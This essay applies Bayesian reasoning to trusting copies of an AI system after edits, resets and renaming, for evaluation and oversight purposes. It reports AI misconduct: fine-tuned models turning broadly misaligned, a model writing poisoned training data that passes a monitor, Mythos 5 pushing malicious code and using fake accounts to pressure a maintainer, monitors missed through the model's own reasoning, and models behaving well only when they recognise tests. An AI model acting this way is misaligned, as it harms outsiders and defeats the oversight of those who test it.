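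No number of clean jobs could bring the estimated failure rate below 2%, because an edited copy that is "no worse" may be exactly the same. Littlewood and colleagues find this floor even when the engineer is certain of the improvement. To get below it, the engineer has to allow that the old system may have been much better than its stated rate, either by giving a full probability distribution for that rate or by assigning some probability that the old system was perfect.

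### Why the old distribution is optimistic

An engineer who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this prior can be too optimistic once the new system starts passing tests, even though it gives no credit for any improvement.

Suppose the client thinks an unedited copy's breach rate is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The edit can only help, because it leaves a 1% rate unchanged and lowers a 30% rate to 10%. The edited copy then completes ten jobs without a breach.

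A client who keeps the old distribution starts with an expected breach rate of 15.5%. A copy with a 30% breach rate would complete ten jobs without a breach only 2.8% of the time, so after ten clean jobs the client all but rules it out, and the estimate falls to 1.9%. A client who knows that the edit cut bad copies' breach rate from 30% to 10% starts lower, at 5.5%. But the edit also made bad copies harder to detect, because they now complete ten jobs without a breach 35% of the time. This client cannot rule out a bad copy after ten clean jobs, so the estimate falls only to 3.5%.

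The worst case for software has the same form. The new system is only as good as the old one if the old one was very reliable, and if the old one was bad, the new one has improved just enough to pass most of its tests. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's failure rate has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about 1 in 1,000, and the new system is certain to fail no more often. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the new system's expected failure rate is 0.83 in 10,000 if the old distribution is used as the prior, and 1.38 in 10,000 in the worst case. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case rate is about three times the rate obtained from the old distribution.

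For the forty-first copy, this error would be negligible, because Beta(2, 98) puts almost no probability on breach rates high enough for ten clean jobs to rule out. The error grows with the length of the new record, so it matters more to a client who keeps an edited copy for years and starts to rely on its clean history.

### The same system in a new environment

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit that had worked on Ariane 4, in the mistaken belief that the new flights would be no more demanding for it.

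Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through a case of this kind. A driverless car has a clean record from autumn and winter in one city, and its makers want to use that record to support a claim about spring and summer. Dangerous conditions make up 14% of driving situations in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer, which gives 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in the warmer seasons.

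With 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter record, the worst-case confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer situations is 84.4%. Adding a record of 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to 89.9%. The 1,000 winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one.

The benefit then levels off, because a longer winter record cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. Sibling records have the same limit after an edit. Even if the siblings had done a million jobs instead of 2,000, the client's expected breach rate for the edited copy's first job would still be 6.8%, because none of those jobs is evidence about the edit.

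Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object to the common practice of either reusing an old record in full or discarding it, and the mixture prior avoids both. But the car they studied did not change, and they leave updates to the system itself for future work, so an exchange rate of eight to one should not be applied to an edited mind.

### A worst case or a stated prior

The worst-case method appeals to a client who distrusts the mixture. The 10% and the flat alternative are rough guesses, and the estimate after four breaches moves by 17 percentage points if the client guesses differently. The claim "I am 90% confident that the edit did no harm" is easier to defend than a complete distribution.

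However, the method fails on the running example. Littlewood and colleagues consider only new systems that have passed every test, and the forty-first copy has committed a breach. The client is 90% confident that the copy's breach rate is no higher than 2%, which permits a prior that puts 90% on a rate of zero and 10% on a rate of 99%. The breach rules out zero, so under that prior the client must conclude that the copy betrays its clients in 99% of its jobs, even though nine of its ten jobs were clean. To avoid this, the client has to add more beliefs, such as that an edit is very unlikely to make a copy perfect, and soon has to state most of a full prior.

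Even for a clean record, the worst-case calculation can be more conservative than one that ignores the old system. With 90% confidence in the improvement and the earlier Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, 100,000 clean tests support an expected failure rate of 1.14 in 10,000. A classical calculation that uses no old evidence supports that figure with 99% confidence after 40,394 clean tests.

Conservative methods can also fail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that record when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They find that an engineer who tries to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

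A stated mixture therefore seems the better tool for deciding whether to hire a copy. The worst case is more useful for checking a clean record when a failure would be very damaging and the client wants to know how much of the reassurance comes from the prior. Littlewood and colleagues recommend that engineers use it in a similar way, to work out how much unstated confidence in the new system is built into a more optimistic model.

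### Do small edits have small effects?

The client cannot safely set *q* from the size of an edit, because experiments on language models show that an edit's effect need not be proportional to its size.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, training the finished model further on code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the fine-tuned models encouraged users to harm themselves and stated that AI should enslave humans. Experts whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before publication did not expect this result, which is now called *emergent misalignment*. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

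The fine-tuned model misbehaved only some of the time. According to a reader's comment on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the rate for GPT-4o was 20% on the original study's featured questions and 5.7% on another measure. A copy that committed breaches at the lower rate would have a 56% chance of completing ten jobs without one.

The content of the training examples mattered less than what they implied about the assistant. In a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, who worked on the study, says that training on secure code produced no misalignment, and that training on insecure code produced basically none if the user in each example had asked for insecure code and given a reason. A client who looked only at the code in these training sets could not have told the harmful edit from the harmless one.

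Turner and colleagues found the effect in models with only half a billion weights, and produced it with a single "rank-1 adapter", a very small addition to a model's weights. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under a range of conditions, including when they trained reasoning models by reward instead of by example.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A model can fit the bad examples by learning a narrow habit or by becoming worse in general. Both solutions exist inside the model, but the general one fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances. To get only the narrow habit, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing other behaviour. Training therefore tends to push the model towards a broad change the owner never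 asked for, so an edit is better described as a jump than as a small step.

### Edits that pass inspection

If an owner reports that the training data was screened and found clean, that should lower *q*, but not to zero. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (October 2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those the company uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The test was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences.

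A month later, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect of training examples can depend on what else is in the training set. They trained a small model on examples of gaming a test, under a prompt that asked it to do so. The model then gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as before the training. When they mixed in clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate did not change.

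An inspector who had tested the bad examples on their own would have found them almost harmless. The result also limits what a client can learn from an edited copy's first jobs. If all ten jobs came with ordinary instructions, a clean record would lower *q* for ordinary jobs but reveal little about how the copy would behave under unusual instructions, as with the password trigger.

The copy's conduct before an edit is an even weaker guarantee of its conduct afterwards. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of testing a model's answers can certify how it will behave after an update. Two models can give the same answer to every question and still respond differently to the same training, because different sets of weights can produce identical behaviour. Bakman and colleagues also built models that passed standard safety tests but became misaligned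 after a single harmless update. They designed the models to fail this way, so the experiment does not show that such cases are common.

Full copies have an advantage here because they share weights as well as behaviour. If the owner applies the same edit to a spare copy in the same state, the spare should respond in nearly the same way. Suppose the edited spare does 200 varied jobs and commits four breaches, the lineage's usual rate. This lowers *q* from 10% to 0.5% without putting any client at risk. But if the spare commits four breaches in ten jobs, the client should be alarmed about every copy that received the same edit, including those that have not yet done any work.

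*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that rates training data on four features linked to broad misalignment, including whether the data teaches a coherent bad character and whether it reflects a general disregard for the user. Such a rating could help the client set *q* before running any tests, although tests on an edited copy would give more direct evidence.

Edits can also improve conduct. In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce common failures such as deception and flattery. Anthropic's fuller report on the Alignment Science Blog covers ten such failures. The best method still came out safer in a separate audit, and it worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In an interview summarised by Qureshi,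 Evans also suggested that training a model to behave well in a narrow area may make it behave well more broadly. A flat alternative with an average breach rate of 50% is therefore too pessimistic for an edit that the owner designed and tested to make the copy more trustworthy.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some AI systems already edit themselves repeatedly, producing a family tree in which every branch starts with an edit. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the ideal version, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Expected utility here means the program's expected success by the standard it was built to serve. If that standard included everything clients trust the program to do, such a proof would be an excellent reason for them to stay confident after an edit.

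Proofs of this kind are impractical for today's agents, so researchers use tests instead. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent that edits its own code to create new agents, and the system tests each new agent on programming problems. A new agent's score does not include its parent's results, so in the client's terms this is close to setting *q* at 100% after every edit.

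Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, pool results across edits. They call an agent and all its descendants a *clade*, which is a lineage in which every copy has been edited. To decide which agent to edit next, the system gives each one the score

clade score = passed tests in the clade / all tests in the clade

An agent that passed 3 of its own 10 tests, but whose descendants passed 60 of 100, would score 63/110, or 57%. To choose which agent to edit, the system draws a random success rate for each one from a Beta distribution based on the passes and failures of that agent and its descendants, then picks the agent with the highest draw. This method, *Thompson sampling*, can choose an agent with a lower score, especially one with few tests, because its distribution is wide. As the search goes on, the system narrows the distributions, so it chooses the agents with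 the highest scores more often.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared the clade score with the best result each agent's descendants achieved, after removing the test results that would have made the comparison circular. On 60 software problems, the correlation was 0.78 when they gave more weight to agents with more evidence. The scores used by two earlier systems, which are based on an agent's own performance, had correlations of 0.44 and 0.29. Without the weighting, the clade score's lead was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41.

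Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 problems, the Huxley–Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time to find one that solved 56.7%, or 34 problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 1,231 hours and reached 53.3%, or 32 problems. The Huxley–Gödel Machine therefore needed less than half the time, but its agent solved only two more problems. A longer search on all 500 problems in the set raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. Later systems have done better. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a result of 78.3% on the same 60 problems, with a different language model.

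A lineage's record can therefore stay informative through many edits, at least about ability. But the clade score predicts how good an agent's descendants may become, not how the agent itself will behave. The Huxley–Gödel Machine selects its final agent based on each candidate's own passes and failures. A client choosing whom to hire has good reason to put similar weight on tests done after the latest edit.

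The edits also changed only the code and prompts around a language model whose weights stayed the same, so all the descendants shared much of their state. That may be why their results remained related. Wang, Piękos and colleagues say that an agent able to rewrite itself freely may eventually change in unexpected ways, and they ran theirs in an isolated environment. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses more of the family's history, basing each edit on comparisons across tasks and lineages instead of on one agent's latest failure.

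### Would a mind preserve its own values?

A mind that chooses its own edits may have a reason to stay the same in the respects that matter most to it. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A mind judges a possible edit by its current goals. If the edit would change those goals, its future self would work towards different ones, and the current goals would probably suffer. A mind that cares about keeping clients' secrets should therefore refuse an edit that would make it stop caring.

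If this is right, *q* should be lower for edits a mind chooses for itself than for edits others impose on it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the argument, but concludes that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its edits and judges them by its current goals. An agent that judges the future by whatever goals it will have then may prefer to give itself goals that are easy to satisfy.

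Anticipating the consequences is probably the harder condition to meet. Experts did not foresee emergent misalignment, and a well-meaning copy that fine-tunes itself on its own work could also fail to foresee the effects. It is also unclear whether present AI systems have goals stable enough for the argument to apply. In Menon and colleagues' simulated hedge fund, the models that drifted from their instructions did not defend their original goal very well.

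A mind that preserves its values may still change its conduct. A copy that makes itself better at finding information will come across more private files. If it had avoided breaches only because it expected to be caught, getting better at hiding them could raise its breach rate without changing its values. The preserved values may also be bad. If the lineage's 40 recorded breaches came from what the copies value, the argument implies that breaches will continue.

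A client should therefore ask for evidence before applying the record to the modified mind. The easiest evidence to check is which parts of the system the edit could change. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools, prompts and memory, as well as its strategy for rewriting them. The language model's weights and the outermost procedure stay fixed, and the agent has no control over the tests that judge its edits. A client can still rely on such an agent's record for conduct that depends mainly on the weights. Zhou also cites a theoretical result that certain statistical guarantees about learning still hold after self-modification if the set of programs the system can turn itself into is not too complex.

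The client can also consider how well the copy has predicted the effects of its own edits. Suppose it announced before each of thirty edits that its breach rate would stay the same, and independent tests confirmed this every time. With a flat prior, the client would put the chance of a harmful surprise from the next similar edit at 1/32, or about 3%. Without such tests, the copy's assurance that its values are unchanged is much weaker evidence, because a copy whose values had changed might say the same.

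If the evidence is poor, the owner may be able to undo the edit. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that changes to prompts, memory and tools are usually easier to reverse than changes to the model itself. But even a change to the weights is reversible if the owner kept the earlier file. A copy started from that file doesn't have the edit, so the siblings' record applies to it as well as it did before the edit was made.

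## When the record is a biased sample

Every estimate so far has assumed that the jobs on record are a fair sample of the jobs ahead. If they are not, a longer record only makes the client more confident in the wrong rate. Suppose a breach reaches the record with probability *r*ᵦ and a clean job with probability *r*꜀, perhaps because nobody noticed some breaches or because someone removed them. If the true breach rate is θ, the client sees

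visible rate = θ*r*ᵦ / (θ*r*ᵦ + (1 − θ)*r*꜀)

If a lineage commits breaches on 2% of its jobs, and the record includes every clean job but only one breach in ten, the visible breach rate is about 0.2%. That estimate is about ten times too low whether the lineage has done 2,000 jobs or two million. Heavy pooling then does harm because it replaces a copy's own results with a wrong average.

### Copies that vanish with their breaches

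Some owners may delete any copy that commits a breach, along with its record. Suppose an owner starts 100 copies, each with a breach rate of 2% per job, and gives them 50 jobs each. The chance that a copy completes all 50 without a breach is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so about 36 copies remain. Their combined record is 1,800 jobs with no breaches.

A client who sees only these copies might calculate a 95% upper bound on the breach rate, the rate at which 1,800 clean jobs in a row would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − θ)¹⁸⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.17%, but the true rate is twelve times that.

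This mistake is called *survivorship bias*. Any copy still running would have a clean record whatever the lineage's breach rate was, so the client can't infer that rate from the 1,800 jobs. The client needs to know what fraction of the copies survived. If the owner started 100 copies and 36 are still running, the client can solve (1 − θ)⁵⁰ = 0.36 and recover the 2% breach rate.

The deletions also distort κ. All the survivors have zero breaches, so they look perfectly alike and the client will pool their records completely. Starting from Beta(1, 1), a new copy with one breach in ten jobs would get an estimated breach rate of 0.11%.

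If the copies' dispositions differ, the survivors are more reliable on average than the lineage as a whole, because the worst copies were the most likely to disappear. With a lineage prior of Beta(2, 98), a copy that survived 50 jobs has an expected breach rate of 2/150, or 1.3%. A client hiring a survivor can use that figure, but the estimate for a newly started copy should still be 2%, because it has not gone through the same selection.

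### What the owner must log

An owner can retire copies after a breach without misleading anyone, as long as the log survives. The client should divide total breaches by total jobs. In the example, the 100 copies would commit about 64 breaches in about 3,180 jobs, which gives the correct 2%. Averaging the copies' own rates would give about 7.6%, because a copy retired after a breach in its second job counts as 50%.

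The log should record every copy when it starts, including which saved state it came from, and every job before anyone knows the outcome. It should also record every outcome, deletion, reset and edit. Someone other than the owner should hold the log, since the owner benefits from gaps. If it lists 100 starts and the owner can produce records for only 36, a cautious client can assume that each of the other 64 copies committed a breach.

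Resets are easy to overlook. If an owner restores a copy to a state saved just before its breach, the restored copy will honestly report a clean past. The breach is still very direct evidence about the restored copy, because that same state went on to commit it. Testers have a similar problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The testing tool can roll a conversation back and try another line, so the results depend on which branches the testers count.

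Honest owners also miss breaches. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked others in which the models also had internet access. A fourth incident turned up among those in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The breaches that a monitor misses may also share a justification. In one of the incidents, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning. If all the copies in a lineage justify their breaches in the same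 way, a monitor that misses one breach because of that justification will probably miss the others.

### New names for old copies

An owner does not have to delete anything if clients identify copies only by their account names. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an AI agent that can cheat, abandon its reputation and start again. They treat reputation as capital that brings in work. It has a level, which is how good the ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence lies behind them. These resemble the mean and the total weight of a Beta distribution. Leaving aside the cost of honest work, cheating pays if

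immediate gain > future income lost with the reputation + cost of recovering + any penalty

An agent can recover from a bad record more easily when new identities are cheap. Gatta and colleagues point to blockchain markets, where an agent can often create a new identity for very little and nobody has to verify who controls it. A deposit that the agent forfeits for cheating would increase the penalty, but it may also make honest work more expensive.

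Their model is about incentives, but being able to change names easily also affects what a client should infer from an empty record. Suppose 90% of new names belong to new copies with a breach rate of 2%, and the other 10% belong to copies that dropped an old name after a breach and have an average rate of 20%. The client should expect a breach rate of 3.8% from a copy with a new name, so copies that really are new get less trust than their own rate warrants.

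A good reputation attracts larger jobs, where there is more to gain from cheating. A copy could have a genuine record of 500 small jobs done honestly and still cheat the first client who trusts it with a large sum.

Clients can make a bad record harder to escape by attaching records to saved states. A digest identifies a state exactly, whatever name the copy uses. But even a trivial edit changes the digest, so the client also needs the log of forks and edits to connect the new state to the old one.

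### Restarting the saved state

Copying also gives the owner evidence that no human employer has. The owner can save the forty-first copy's present state, start *test copies* from it, and watch how they handle a set of jobs while the original keeps working. The test copies' behavior is evidence about the forty-first copy as it is now, including any edits and everything it has learned since the fork.

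To compare this evidence with the lineage's record, the client needs to allow for differences between conduct in tests and conduct in real jobs. Let *s* be the standard deviation of that difference, and suppose it is as likely to be in one direction as the other. Then *n* test jobs are worth about

1 / (1/*n* + *s*²/(*m*(1 − *m*)))

real jobs by the copy. If *m* is 2% and *s* is 1.4 percentage points, 200 test jobs are worth 67 real ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 100. In the earlier example of unlimited drift, the lineage's record was worth 99 jobs after nine months and 39 after two years, so the 200 test jobs would be the better guide after two years but not after nine months. After a major edit they could be better immediately.

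Test copies can also show whether good conduct was luck. In another incident Anthropic investigated, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. Anthropic restarted the model many times from that point, and it stopped in only about 5% of the runs. Anyone who saw only the original transcript would have overestimated the model's restraint.

A replay's results depend on where it starts. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and added a reminder of which systems were off limits, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped at once in only 40%. A replay from the middle of an attack measures how a mind behaves with that attack already in its context. If a client will hire the copy at the start of a job, the test copies should start there too.

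The method assumes that a test copy behaves as the hired copy would. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, conjectures that an agent may behave differently if it knows that someone can save, reset or duplicate it, because it may have less to lose. Brunet adds that a saved file cannot by itself change the behaviour of an agent that does not know about it. On this view, the difference would depend on what the test copy believes about its situation.

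### A replayed incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

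Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI. They restarted the model from a summary of its work just before it submitted the code, and simulated everything it then encountered. They added up to sixteen clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all sixteen, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

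But when the researchers asked the model directly, it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person. Interviewing test copies instead of giving them work would have falsely reassured a client.

Those runs all came from one situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model might attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

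Opus 4.8, an earlier model, did so in 8%, though most of its runs ended early because it ran out of context. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had rated its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Those tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, so they did not represent the job in which the model went wrong.

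The later models may have behaved better because they are more trustworthy, or because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed.

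Anthropic has some experimental support for that view. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it in two ways, one of which included more exercises in respecting limits. The version trained with those extra exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, so a version that had merely become better at spotting tests might also have scored well.

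Counting the runs in which a model says it is being tested probably understates how often it suspects it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes, reports that Anthropic looked for signs of suspicion inside an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found them in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

A model that suspects a situation is fake may behave better than usual because it thinks it is being judged, but it may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's own simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it had reasoned that the situation was fake in some way. The client should not dismiss such results, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way when its targets were real.

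### How much good conduct under test is worth

The value of a clean test depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the result is from a sound copy than from a badly disposed one:

P(clean test | sound) / P(clean test | badly disposed)

Suppose a sound copy breaches trust in 2% of jobs. A badly disposed copy does so in 30% of jobs, but behaves exactly like a sound one whenever it recognises a test. Before testing, the client thinks there is a 10% chance that the copy is badly disposed.

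| When a badly disposed copy recognises a test | Ratio after 20 clean jobs | Ratio after 100 clean jobs | Chance of a bad disposition after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 837 | over 10¹⁴ | almost 0% |
| In half the jobs, independently | 22 | about 5 million | almost 0% |
| In 90% of jobs, independently | 1.8 | 18 | 0.6% |
| 90% chance of recognising the whole series | 1.11 | 1.11 | 9.1% |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 10% |

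If the copy always recognises tests, both kinds of copy are equally likely to pass, so the client learns nothing. The fourth row is nearly as bad, because its ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9 however long the series is. A badly disposed copy has a 90% chance of noticing that the whole series is a test and behaving well throughout. Tests are likely to fail this way if they share a template, a server and the same artificial-looking client.

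A breach during a test is more informative than a clean test job. If a badly disposed copy has a 90% chance of recognising each test job, independently of the others, it will breach trust in 4.8% of all test jobs on average, compared with 2% for a sound copy. One breach then offsets the evidence from about thirty clean jobs.

### Observation the copy does not expect

A client can recover much of the lost evidence by making tests harder to recognise. In the table, 20 clean jobs provide more evidence when a badly disposed copy recognises half of them as tests than 100 do when it recognises 90%. The best evidence comes from ordinary work, with an auditor checking a random sample of jobs afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only when Anthropic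 monitored the model in internal use.

Conduct that a copy does not expect anyone to see is especially useful evidence. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at points during its incident whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. When Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the rate rose to 27%. The effect is modest and concerns the model's statements rather than its actions, but it suggests that the expected audience can matter.

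The client should also vary the stakes, since a copy that would betray a client only for a large reward will pass every small test. High-stakes tests are harder to keep inconspicuous, because a large sum left unguarded looks staged. Starting a test copy partway through a real job can help, since its recent memories are then genuine. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in one set of models. But when it tested whether they would continue sabotage already under way, most of the models did so in a small fraction of cases, and Mythos Preview had the highest rate at 7%.

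Copying also makes tests harder to recognize. If the owner starts two copies from one state and picks one at random for the real job, neither can tell from its memories whether it is doing that job or being tested. A badly disposed copy that finds no clues in the job itself may behave well in either case for fear of a test, which is good enough for the client as long as the uncertainty lasts. Similarly, if the client will watch the real jobs as closely as the tests, the client only needs to predict how the copy behaves when watched.

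### A bias that all the copies share

Testing more copies helps only if they do not all recognise the test together. Suppose forty copies each complete the 20-job series without a breach, and that the copies are either all sound or all badly disposed. If each badly disposed copy had an independent 90% chance of recognising the series, the forty clean results would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 67. If instead either all of them would recognise it or none would, the ratio is still 1.11. Full copies that take the same test soon after the fork will probably be close to the second case, because they notice the same clues and reason about them the same way.

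Varying the tests is therefore better than adding copies. The client can also measure the bias directly. Suppose an auditor secretly checks 1,000 of the siblings' ordinary jobs and finds 25 breaches, while 1,000 similar jobs under open observation contain only 5. Open observation has cut the breach rate about fivefold. If the forty-first copy reasons about being watched the way its siblings do, a breach rate of 1% in its openly observed jobs suggests a rate of about 5% elsewhere. With so few breaches under observation, the true factor could easily be three or eight.
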